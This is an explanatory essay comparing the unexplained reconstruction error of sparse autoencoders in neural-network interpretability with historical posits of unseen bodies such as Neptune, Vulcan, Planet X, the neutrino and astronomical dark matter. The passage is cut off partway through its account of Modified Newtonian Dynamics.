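# Posited hidden structure in neural network interpretability, compared with Neptune, Vulcan and the neutrino

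## Reconstruction error and the explanations proposed for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers break the internal state of a network, such as a language model, into parts and try to work out what each part does. One of the most common tools for finding these parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that reconstructs the larger network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In practice, the reconstruction always has some error, and researchers have proposed several kinds of unobserved structure to explain it.

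Astronomers and physicists have also proposed unseen objects to explain discrepancies in their observations. Astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone identified it through a telescope. Physicists proposed the neutrino, a particle, to account for energy missing from radioactive decay, and detected it decades later. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed a planet inside the orbit of Mercury, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but it does not exist. Whether the proposals about neural networks resemble Neptune, the neutrino or Vulcan depends a good deal on what a dictionary is and what it leaves out.

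### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a vector for each token, called the activation, which often contains a few thousand numbers.

Interpreting an activation one number at a time works badly, even though in parts of the network each number is the output of a single artificial neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature here is a unit of information that the network itself represents, for instance that the text is in French or mentions a dog. The linear representation hypothesis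 is that an activation is a sum of such features, each with its own direction or subspace.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the hypothesis into two claims, that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the intensity of a concept is the scale of its vector. They also distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. They judge that some published work has already shown the strong version to be false for some models, while the weak version has decent support. Neither claim requires a feature to be one-dimensional. A two-dimensional feature, for example, could still add and scale as the hypothesis requires. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an earlier definition from his own group had conflated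 linearity with one-dimensionality.

A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more than a thousand features. In superposition, the model represents more features than the activation has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. Interference is uncommon if each feature is rarely active.

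*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. It stores two independent features, each present with probability $p$, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ is read as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is once in ten thousand tokens, and the readout recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. A linear readout of the same number recovers at most 50 percent, however rare the features are. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires a nonlinear step, which an SAE has.

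### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step, which in one common design sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and in another keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Each of the $M$ entries is a latent with a fixed direction, given by one column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction and adds up the results. The number $M$ is the dictionary width, and L0 is the average number of latents active at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) documents a large set of open dictionaries from Google, in which single-layer SAEs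 range from about 16,000 to a million latents in width, with L0 targets between 10 and 150.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much squared error one more active latent has to save in order to pay for itself. Without the penalty a dictionary this wide could copy the activation without decomposing it into anything. (Bricken's group penalised the sum of the latents' values instead of their number.)

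Neither term refers to the network's own features. Careful authors therefore distinguish a latent, one learned unit of a dictionary, from a feature, whose existence is a claim about the network. McDougall and colleagues adopt the word "latent" to mark this distinction. Earlier papers tended to call both features, although Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, treat recovering a network's structure as a separate endpoint from the reconstruction and sparsity that training rewards.

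Leo Gao and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space. This extreme case would be a lookup table that captured no structure, despite having no reconstruction error.

### The error, worked by hand

The reconstruction error is the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. Anyone with the network and the dictionary can compute it for any token.

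Suppose activations have three numbers and the network has three features. French text has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$, legal vocabulary has $(0, 1, 0)$, and tenancy disputes have $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with legal vocabulary. On some token the three features have strengths 3, 2 and 5. The activation is

$$3\,(1,0,0) + 2\,(0,1,0) + 5\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (3, 5, 4).$$

A dictionary without bias terms might have two latents, one pointing exactly along French and the other exactly along legal vocabulary. If the latents took the true strengths, 3 and 2, the reconstruction would be $(3, 2, 0)$ and the error would be $(0, 3, 4)$, which is exactly the missing feature's contribution and has a squared length of 25. If the legal latent instead rose to 5, the reconstruction would be $(3, 5, 0)$ and the error would be $(0, 0, 4)$, with a squared length of 16. Training favours the second solution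 because its squared error is smaller.

The legal latent now has the value 5, when the true value of its feature is 2, because it has absorbed part of the tenancy feature. The error points along $(0, 0, 1)$, which is not the direction of any feature in the network. Someone with only the error vector could tell that something was missing but would get its direction and strength wrong.

Researchers measure a dictionary's performance over many tokens by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is its mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. Zero is perfect reconstruction, and one is no better than guessing the average. Suppose the example's data are four activations, $(3,5,4)$, $(3,1,0)$, $(1,5,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, with the tenancy feature present only in the first. The average is $(2,3,1)$, the squared distances from it sum to 32,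 and the dictionary's squared errors sum to 16, all from the first token, so the FVU is 0.5. If the tenancy feature appeared once in 400 tokens instead of once in four, with everything else in the same proportions, the FVU would drop to about 0.008, even though the dictionary would still lack the feature entirely.

### What researchers observe and what they posit

Errors in real networks are substantial. For Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google with 26 layers, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives an FVU of 0.06 at layer 0, rising to 0.53 at layer 22. These values were measured on the study's own task prompts, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 100. What the dictionaries miss also affects model behavior. According to Sharkey and colleagues, inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 worsened its text prediction to the level of a model trained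 with a tenth of the computing power.

Measurements of reconstruction error are observations. They depend on the dictionary, since a wider one, or one with a higher L0, will usually give a smaller error on the same network. But for a given dictionary, the error is calculated by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activations, and accepting the result requires no belief about hidden structure. A posit is a claim that something not yet observed exists and accounts for a known discrepancy, and it can be false even when the discrepancy is real.

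Some of the error comes from ordinary faults in fitting the dictionary and can be explained without positing hidden structure. Shi and colleagues list two such faults. A penalty on the size of latent values shrinks them, so even a latent with exactly the right direction contributes too little to the reconstruction. Some latents also "die" in training, meaning that they never activate again, which leaves the dictionary with fewer working latents than it was built with. A proposal about hidden structure has to account only for the error that remains after such faults.

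Four explanations for reconstruction error have received the most attention. Networks may have enormous numbers of features so rare that current dictionaries are too small to include latents for them, a possibility Olah described as the "dark matter" of neural networks. Activations may contain a nonlinear component, or a dense one that is active on most tokens and spread over many directions, and a sparse sum of fixed directions would represent either poorly. Some features may be curved, such as a circle with the days of the week arranged in order, so a dictionary of straight directions has to represent them piece by piece. Some computation may also run across several layers or through parts of the network that current circuit explanations do not capture.

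An alternative to all four explanations is that the dictionary framework itself is wrong. If activations are not sparse sums of features, the error measures how badly the framework fits them, and searching for missing ingredients would be like searching for Vulcan, a planet that did not exist.

### Three quantities called "dark matter"

The term "dark matter" caught on and is now used for at least three different measurements. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for unexplained variance in activations, which is what FVU measures.

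"Dark matter" also has a meaning in work on circuit diagrams, which trace how latents influence one another between a prompt and the model's output. Researchers often build these diagrams from transcoders, dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input rather than just reconstruct the input. An error node represents whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the total still matches the layer's actual output. "Dark matter" can then mean the share of influence, weighted by strength, that travels along paths through error nodes. More loosely, it can mean the share of prompts for which the researchers did not find the diagram's explanation satisfying.

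Shi and colleagues tabulate published figures of all three kinds and conclude that they cannot be compared directly. One kind is a share of the variance summed over many activations, another is a share of path strength within diagrams, and the third is a share of prompts. The figures also come from different models and types of dictionary. A path counts as unexplained if there is an error node anywhere on it, so a method may score better partly because it yields shorter paths. The prompt count depends on what the researchers themselves judged satisfactory.

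In the toy example, the three measures can differ widely even when the network and the dictionary are held fixed. In the version where the tenancy feature appears once in 400 tokens, the FVU is 0.8 percent. If the next layer uses only the third number of the activation, 100 percent of the influence on that layer passes through the error node on the one token where the tenancy feature is active, because the reconstruction has a zero in the third place. If each token is treated as a separate prompt, the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation is 1 in 400, or 0.25 percent. No formula converts any of these numbers into another, because the result depends on what later layers do with the missing part.

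In trained networks, too, a component's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its influence on the output. Shi's survey describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a language model's representations of concepts into two components: a sparse combination of directions to which the model's choice of words is especially sensitive, and everything else. The word-related component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the experimenters swapped it for the corresponding component of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainder. The exact rates should be read with some caution, because the model is proprietary and the survey found no replication. Conversely, Braun and colleagues found, in a study the survey also cites, that the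 direction with the highest variance at one site in a network had no detectable effect after the first token position, although an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for it.

Only some of the posited structures would necessarily cause reconstruction error. Rare features and dense structure would both leave variance unexplained. Curvature need not, because a wide enough dictionary can approximate a curve with many short straight pieces. A computation that runs across several layers need not either, because each layer's activations could be reconstructed almost perfectly while the diagram connecting them was still wrong. FVU is therefore poor evidence for or against curvature and cross-layer computation.

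## Five historical posits: Neptune, Vulcan, Planet X, the neutrino and astronomical dark matter

Astronomers use the word "residual" for the gap between where a planet appears and where their calculations put it. A dictionary's reconstruction error is a residual in the same sense. Planet X and astronomical dark matter are less clear-cut cases than Neptune, Vulcan and the neutrino. Astronomers searching for the proposed Planet X found Pluto, which could not have caused the residuals that prompted the search. Several kinds of observation support astronomical dark matter, but no laboratory has detected it.

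### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found 17 earlier records, the oldest from 1690, in which observers had mistaken it for a star. No calculated orbit fitted both the old and the new observations, even with the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn included. The residuals, or differences between the observed and predicted positions, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and then grew larger than ever. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) puts them at 50 to 100 arcseconds around the time of Neptune's discovery. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across.

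Astronomers considered several explanations besides a new planet. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations, but new observations soon departed from his tables too. A comet might have struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single impact would not explain why the deviations kept changing. Others proposed a resisting medium in space or a massive moon, but neither fitted the recorded positions, which spanned more than a century. Finally, gravity might weaken differently so far from the Sun.

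Urbain Le Verrier, a French specialist in planetary orbits, regarded changing the law of gravity as a last resort. His reason, quoted by Laskar (2017) in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, was that people had blamed gravitation for unexplained irregularities before, and closer examination had always vindicated it. Le Verrier first checked the discrepancy itself by recalculating the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, working through the old observations again and selecting 262 modern ones. The residuals became noticeably smaller but still exceeded the errors of observation.

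He then had to work backwards from the disturbance to the planet causing it. Nobody had ever seen Uranus undisturbed, so both its true orbit and the new planet's were unknown. The data also fit different combinations of mass and distance, because a heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one nearby does. Le Verrier therefore assumed a distance of about 38 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), roughly twice that of Uranus, based on the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets.

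On 1 June 1846 Le Verrier gave a rough position for Neptune, with an estimated error of 10 degrees. By 31 August he had a complete orbit, a mass and a narrower position, and he predicted that a good telescope would show the planet as a disc 3.3 arcseconds wide. Including Neptune in his calculations reduced the residuals for Uranus to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations. This agreement was encouraging, but he had adjusted Neptune's orbit to produce it. Astronomers could check the predicted position and disc with a telescope.

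Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. He also wrote to Otto von Struve at Pulkovo, near St Petersburg, according to *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021). Galle got his letter on 23 September and searched that night with Heinrich d'Arrest, a student. They first looked for a disc but found none. D'Arrest then suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, so Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them off, until they came to an object that was not on the chart. By the following night it had moved. Its longitude, measured around the Sun, was 327°24′. Le Verrier had predicted 326°32′, a difference of 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree.

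James Challis had been searching from Cambridge since late July, partly because of similar calculations by John Couch Adams. He recorded the planet in August without recognising it. Adams's predicted positions ranged over about 20 degrees, which made the search harder.

Neptune's orbit was a surprise. The American astronomer Sears Walker calculated it properly after finding that observers in Paris had recorded the planet as a star in 1795, which gave him a long enough baseline.

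| | Le Verrier, August 1846 | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.15 AU | 30.11 AU |
| Orbital period | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass, as a fraction of the Sun's | 1/9,300 | about 1/19,400 |

Neptune's true average distance from the Sun was well outside Le Verrier's published limits of 35.04 to 37.90 AU. Benjamin Peirce, a professor at Harvard, declared that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had calculated and that finding it had been a "happy accident". He changed his mind after working out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton. With the right mass and orbit, Neptune accounted for the motion of Uranus, including the 1690 observation that had fitted worst in the earlier calculations.

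Krajnović explains how Le Verrier's orbit could be so wrong and still give such a good position. Neptune had its strongest recent effect on Uranus around 1822, when the two planets lined up on the same side of the Sun. Le Verrier's orbit was too large on average but also too elongated, so its near end came close to Neptune's real path during the decades that mattered for the prediction. The residuals constrained the planet's direction well but the rest of its orbit rather poorly. Galle's sighting confirmed that there was a planet in that direction but did little to confirm the other numbers in the table.

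### Vulcan

Le Verrier then returned to studying Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly forward around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pulls of the other planets should advance it by 526.7 arcseconds a century, of which Venus contributed 280.6, Jupiter 152.6 and the Earth 83.6. Ni (2005), in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, reports that Le Verrier compared this with 397 observations from Paris and 14 transits, in which Mercury crosses the face of the Sun. The observations required another 38 arcseconds a century. The transits were accurate to about one arcsecond, so measurement error was an unlikely explanation. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, using better calculations and more data, raised the estimate of the excess to 42.95, close to the modern value of 42.98.

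One possibility was that Venus was heavier than astronomers thought. Since Venus contributed 280.6 arcseconds, an extra 38 would require about 13.5 percent more mass. The two contemporary estimates of Venus's mass that Laskar gives differ by only about 3 percent. A heavier Venus would also have disturbed the Earth's orbit by more than observations allowed, and Le Verrier rejected the idea.

Le Verrier instead proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) points out that the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion constrained the combination of such a planet's mass and distance. The effect depends approximately on the mass multiplied by the square of the distance from the Sun, so a planet half as far out would need four times the mass. Le Verrier doubted that astronomers could have overlooked a single planet as large as Mercury, and considered a belt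 of small bodies more likely.

A single planet seemed more plausible after Edmond Lescarbault, a French country doctor, reported that he had watched a black dot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him and was convinced. In January 1860 he announced the discovery of Vulcan. He calculated from Lescarbault's observation that the planet orbited 21 million kilometres from the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer in Brazil, said he had been studying the Sun at the same moment with a more powerful telescope and had seen nothing.

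Even if the dot was real, it had far too little mass to explain Mercury's motion. Le Verrier estimated from its apparent size that its mass was about one seventeenth of Mercury's, so other bodies would have had to supply nearly all of the effect.

A planet so close to the Sun should cross its face regularly and be visible near it during a total eclipse. Le Verrier announced dates for several transits, and when Vulcan failed to appear he adjusted its orbit and announced more. Plenty of reported sightings seemed to support the planet's existence. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed transits by unknown bodies between 1761 and 1865. But many of the reports that reached Le Verrier had no date or accurate time, and he could revise the orbit to fit each new one.

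The most credible sightings of Vulcan came from the eclipse of 29 July 1878. James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, both experienced observers, each reported two unfamiliar objects near the Sun from different places in the western United States, but their positions did not agree. The astronomer C. H. F. Peters argued that they had mistaken known stars for planets, and that the pencil-and-cardboard device Watson used to record positions was too inaccurate to rule this out. Astronomers searched during later eclipses without success. In 1908, after photographing three eclipses, William Campbell and Charles Perrine of the Lick Observatory declared the observational side of the problem closed.

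Searches like these could rule out a sizable planet much more easily than a large number of small bodies, and they were of little use against dust, which nobody expected to see as a dot crossing the Sun. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed Mercury's advance to a cloud of the dust that reflects sunlight as a faint glow called the zodiacal light. But the dust's gravity would have other effects too. Newcomb had earlier objected to a ring of small bodies because one massive enough to explain the advance would also shift the planes of the inner planets' orbits in ways that observations did not support.

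Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, proposed in 1894 that gravity did not follow an exact inverse-square law. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) gives the exponent he needed, 2.00000016 instead of 2. The calculation is short. If gravity falls off as $1/r^n$, a planet on a nearly circular orbit travels an angle of

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{3-n}}$$

from one perihelion to the next. At $n = 2$ this is exactly one full turn, so the perihelion stays put. At $n = 2 + \delta$, with $\delta$ very small, it is one full turn plus about $\pi\delta$. For $\delta = 0.00000016$ the extra angle is about 0.104 arcseconds, and Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

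Hall chose the exponent to produce that answer, so getting it was no evidence for the law. But the same exponent would have to apply to every orbit. The Moon orbits the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its nearest point would advance about 140 arcseconds per century more than calculated. By 1903 Ernest Brown's detailed theory of the Moon's motion had ruled out such a discrepancy.

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. It gives an extra advance on each orbit of

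$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the average distance and eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this works out at 43 arcseconds a century. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The extra advance is smaller for planets farther from the Sun, about 9 arcseconds a century for Venus and 4 for the Earth. The theory also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure Einstein had derived in 1911. British expeditions found reasonable agreement during the eclipse of 1919, although Ni notes that no such measurement before 1960 was more accurate than 10 to 20 percent.

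Le Verrier followed almost the same reasoning for Mercury as for Uranus. He checked the calculations, ruled out a simpler correction and kept Newton's law. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was also real, and he measured it well. In 1859 he could not have known from his method or the quality of his data that Vulcan did not exist.

### Planet X

Neptune's gravity explained most of the differences between Uranus's observed and predicted positions, but discrepancies of a few arcseconds remained. Some astronomers thought another planet might be causing them. The most persistent was Percival Lowell, who had founded an observatory in Arizona and called the object Planet X. In 1915 he predicted a planet of about seven Earth masses, 43 AU from the Sun. He expected it to be fairly bright, with a disc about one arcsecond wide. His analysis gave two possible positions for it.

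Lowell died in 1916 without finding it. His observatory had in fact photographed Pluto in March 1915, but nobody noticed the faint image.

In 1929 the observatory gave the search to Clyde Tombaugh, who was 22. He photographed each region of the sky more than once, days apart, and used a machine to switch back and forth between the photographs, which made any moving object appear to jump. He decided to cover the whole zodiac, the band of sky in which the planets move, instead of only the areas Lowell had recommended. On 18 February 1930, after examining nearly two million stars, he found a moving object six degrees from one of Lowell's two positions.

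The six-degree match was only modest evidence for Lowell's prediction, though it seemed close enough to vindicate him. A random point on the zodiac has about a 1 in 15 chance of falling within six degrees of one of two given positions. Pluto's appearance fit the prediction less well. It showed no disc and was about six times dimmer than Lowell had predicted. A body that dim had to be either small or very dark. Astronomers still expected it to be massive enough to disturb other planets, so they inferred a surface about as dark as asphalt.

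Pluto's mass was not settled until 1978, when James Christy discovered its moon, Charon. The size and period of a moon's orbit give the mass of the planet it circles. Pluto's mass turned out to be about 0.2 percent of the Earth's, or roughly one three-thousandth of what Lowell had calculated, which was too small to have measurably disturbed Uranus's orbit.

That left the residuals without an explanation, and for a while some astronomers looked for a tenth planet. When Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989, the planet's pull on the spacecraft let astronomers measure Neptune's mass more accurately. It was about 0.5 percent lower than the accepted value. Calculations of Uranus's orbit include Neptune's pull, so the old value had made the predicted path slightly wrong, and the difference looked like the effect of an unknown body. Myles Standish of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory recalculated the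 orbits with the new mass in 1993, and the evidence for an additional planet disappeared.

Lowell's prediction motivated the search for Pluto, but Tombaugh found it because he searched the zodiac systematically, and any survey that thorough would have found it. The discovery therefore gave no support to Lowell's explanation of the residuals, although for decades it appeared to. A similar mistake is possible with a dictionary, because latents that shrink the features they represent leave an error that can look like a missing feature. Someone who searched for new features because of that error might well find some, but they would not be its cause.

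### The neutrino

In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into a nucleus of a different element. The nuclei before and after have fixed energies. If nothing else is emitted, conservation of energy and momentum requires every electron from a given kind of nucleus to have the same energy. Alpha particles, which other nuclei emit, behave this way.

Early experiments seemed to show that the electrons emitted in beta decay also had a single energy. Franklin, in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*, traces part of the evidence to a circular argument. Physicists assumed that electrons with a single energy would be absorbed exponentially as they passed through metal foil, observed exponential absorption and concluded that the electrons had a single energy. William Wilson then tested the assumption and found that electrons with a single energy were not absorbed exponentially,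 while electrons with a mixture of energies were.

In 1914 James Chadwick measured electrons at every energy up to a maximum. Lise Meitner, among others, suspected that all the electrons started with the maximum energy and lost varying amounts on the way out, for instance by colliding with other electrons in the atom. To test this, Charles Ellis and William Wooster placed a radioactive source, radium E, in a calorimeter, which measures heat. Any energy the electrons lost on the way out would stay in the calorimeter and be included in the heat it measured.

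The electrons from radium E had energies of up to 1,050,000 electronvolts, with an average of 390,000. If they all left the nucleus with the maximum energy, the heat should have been at least 1,050,000 electronvolts per decay. If they left with different energies, it should have been close to 390,000. Their 1927 paper, *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*, reported roughly 350,000, which confirmed the lower figure and meant that, on average, nearly two thirds of the energy was missing. Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment and got the same result.

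Niels Bohr was ready to give up the strict conservation of energy. He suggested that it might hold only on average over many decays, not in each one. This was less eccentric than it now sounds, since physicists had recently had to abandon several classical principles inside the atom. According to *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009), Einstein and Walther Nernst had each considered something similar in the 1910s. Wolfgang Pauli, an Austrian theorist, disagreed and asked Bohr whether he intended to "mistreat the poor energy law further".

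Pauli set out his own solution in *Pauli's letter of the 4th of December 1930*, sent to a meeting of radioactivity specialists. He proposed that the nucleus emits an electrically neutral particle along with the electron, and that their energies always add up to the same total. The electron could then have any energy up to the maximum. He gave the new particle a spin (a fixed amount of intrinsic rotation) of 1/2 and a mass no more than a hundredth of the proton's. He called the idea a "desperate remedy" and admitted that people should already have seen such particles if they existed. In a passage that appears in Symmetry's *neutrino invention*, he asked his colleagues how likely they were to find experimental evidence for it.

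Pauli also hoped that the particle would solve a problem with nuclear spin. Physicists then thought that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons, so a nitrogen nucleus would need 14 protons and 7 electrons. An odd number of particles with spin 1/2 cannot have a whole-number total spin, but measurements showed that nitrogen's total was a whole number. Pauli hoped that his particles, sitting inside the nucleus, would make up the difference. In 1932, however, Chadwick discovered the neutron, a much heavier neutral particle, and the nitrogen nucleus turned out to contain 7 protons and 7 neutrons, with none of Pauli's particles. His light particle was still needed to balance energy and spin in beta decay, and it became known as the neutrino.

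Many physicists remained sceptical. Hadjiivanov (2018), in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*, reports that Pauli's idea was received coolly at a meeting in Pasadena in 1931, but that Enrico Fermi liked it immediately when the two discussed it in Rome that October. Fermi then turned the idea into a quantitative theory, which he published in 1933 and 1934. In his theory, the electron and the neutrino are created when a neutron turns into a proton, rather than existing in the nucleus beforehand. An atom similarly creates a particle of light when it emits one.

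The theory predicted how many electrons there should be at each energy. If the neutrino has no mass, and ignoring a correction for the electric charge of the nucleus, the number with momentum $p$ is proportional to

$$p^2\,(Q - T)^2$$

where $T$ is the electron's kinetic energy and $Q$ is the energy that the two particles share. The factor $p^2$ comes from the number of states open to the electron, and $(Q - T)^2$ from the number open to the neutrino. The curve falls to zero when the electron takes everything. Bohr's proposal gave no reason for this shape, or even for a sharp upper limit. Fermi pointed out that a neutrino with mass would change the curve near that limit, and physicists still use the method. KATRIN, an experiment in Germany, used it in 2025 to show that the neutrino's mass is below 0.45 electronvolts, less than a millionth of the electron's.

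According to *The Neutrino*, physicists took the match between Fermi's curve and the measured spectra as strong, though indirect, evidence for the particle. Radium E, the best-studied case, did not fit at first because it belongs to a class of decays that needs a more complicated formula. Bohr conceded in 1936 that the growing agreement between experiments and Fermi's theory had largely removed the grounds for doubting conservation, in a passage quoted in *Neutrinos and the Standard Model*.

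Fermi's theory also had a single constant that set the strength of the interaction. Measured decay rates fixed its value, which determined how often a neutrino would react with matter. In 1934, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that the cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutrino, was less than $10^{-44}$ square centimetres. A neutrino could pass through about a thousand light years of solid matter before reacting. They concluded that there was no practical way to observe one.

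Nuclear reactors changed this because they emit enormous numbers of neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos). *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics* credits Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their team with the definitive observation, at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina in 1956. Their detector contained tanks of water with dissolved cadmium. Occasionally a neutrino hit a proton in the water and turned it into a neutron, releasing a positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron. Almost at once, the positron met an electron and the two annihilated, producing a pair of gamma rays. A few microseconds later a cadmium nucleus captured the neutron and released more gamma rays, completing a sequence that very little else produces with that delay.

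They recorded about three such events an hour above background while the reactor was running. This corresponded to a cross-section of $6.3 \times 10^{-44}$ square centimetres, with an uncertainty of about 25 percent, compared with a theoretical value at the time of about $6 \times 10^{-44}$. Pauli, who had waited nearly 26 years, replied to the news that "everything comes to him who knows how to wait", according to CERN's *December 1930*.

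Within a year, physicists discovered that processes like beta decay distinguish left from right, and the revised theory doubled the predicted cross-section, which no longer matched the 1956 measurement. Reines and Cowan re-examined their experiment and found that they had greatly overestimated the detector's efficiency. In 1959 they published a new value of about $11 \times 10^{-44}$, which agreed with the new prediction. The evidence for the neutrino's existence did not depend on this factor of two, because the paired signals had already shown that the reaction was taking place. But the 1956 result was a much weaker check on the predicted rate than it had appeared.

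### Astronomical dark matter

In 1933 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky studied the Coma cluster, a group of hundreds of galaxies held together by gravity. He estimated the galaxies' mass from the light they emitted and calculated that they should move at about 80 kilometres per second relative to one another. The measured speeds were 1,000 kilometres per second or more. He concluded that the cluster could hold together only if its average density was at least 400 times what its visible matter implied, and he suggested that "dark matter" made up the difference.

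Zwicky's ratio was inflated by a factor of about eight because he used the expansion rate of the universe accepted at the time, which was about eight times the modern value. Astronomers later discovered that clusters also contain hot gas, visible only in X-rays, with several times the mass of the stars. Part of Zwicky's missing matter was therefore ordinary matter that his instruments could not detect, but a large discrepancy remained after astronomers counted it.

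Individual galaxies showed a similar problem. A star at distance $r$ from the centre of a galaxy should orbit at a speed of about

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{G\,M(r)}{r}}$$

where $M(r)$ is the mass inside its orbit. Beyond most of the visible matter, $M(r)$ should hardly increase, so the speed should fall. Vera Rubin and Kent Ford measured the Andromeda galaxy in 1970, and they and others studied many more galaxies over the following decade. The speeds typically stayed about the same as far out as anyone could measure. A constant speed means that $M(r)$ keeps growing in proportion to $r$, long after the starlight has faded.

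Astronomers could explain each galaxy's rotation speeds by positing a halo of unseen matter of the right size and shape around it. Since they inferred the halo from those same speeds, a good fit for one galaxy was weak evidence that the halo was real.

Better evidence came from observations that do not depend on orbital speeds. Mass bends light, so a cluster distorts the images of galaxies behind it, and astronomers can use the distortions to map the cluster's mass. In 2006 a team led by Douglas Clowe published such a map of the Bullet Cluster, in which two clusters have passed through each other. The collision slowed the hot gas, which contains most of the ordinary matter, and left it in the middle, while the galaxies were too far apart to collide and kept moving. If the gas were the main source of gravity, the map would have shown most of the mass in the middle. Instead it showed most of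 the mass with the galaxies on either side, where dark matter would be if its particles rarely collide with anything.

The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, provides further evidence for dark matter. Before the first atoms formed, light pushed against ordinary matter and made it oscillate in and out of the denser regions. Gravity would have acted on dark matter, but the pressure of light would not, so the relative strengths of the oscillations depend on how much of each kind of matter there was. Measurements from the Planck satellite imply about 5.4 times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. The amount of ordinary matter inferred from the Planck data also agrees with an estimate from deuterium, a form of hydrogen that nuclear reactions produced in the first minutes of the universe. This evidence does not depend on the orbits of stars or galaxies.

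The main alternative is to change the laws of motion or gravity. In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), in which the usual laws fail at very low accelerations. Below a threshold $a_0$ of about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, the actual acceleration is the geometric mean of $a_0$ and the Newtonian value. For a star far from the centre of a galaxy of mass $M$, this gives

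$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \sqrt{a_0 \cdot \frac{GM}{r^2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^4 = G M a_0$$

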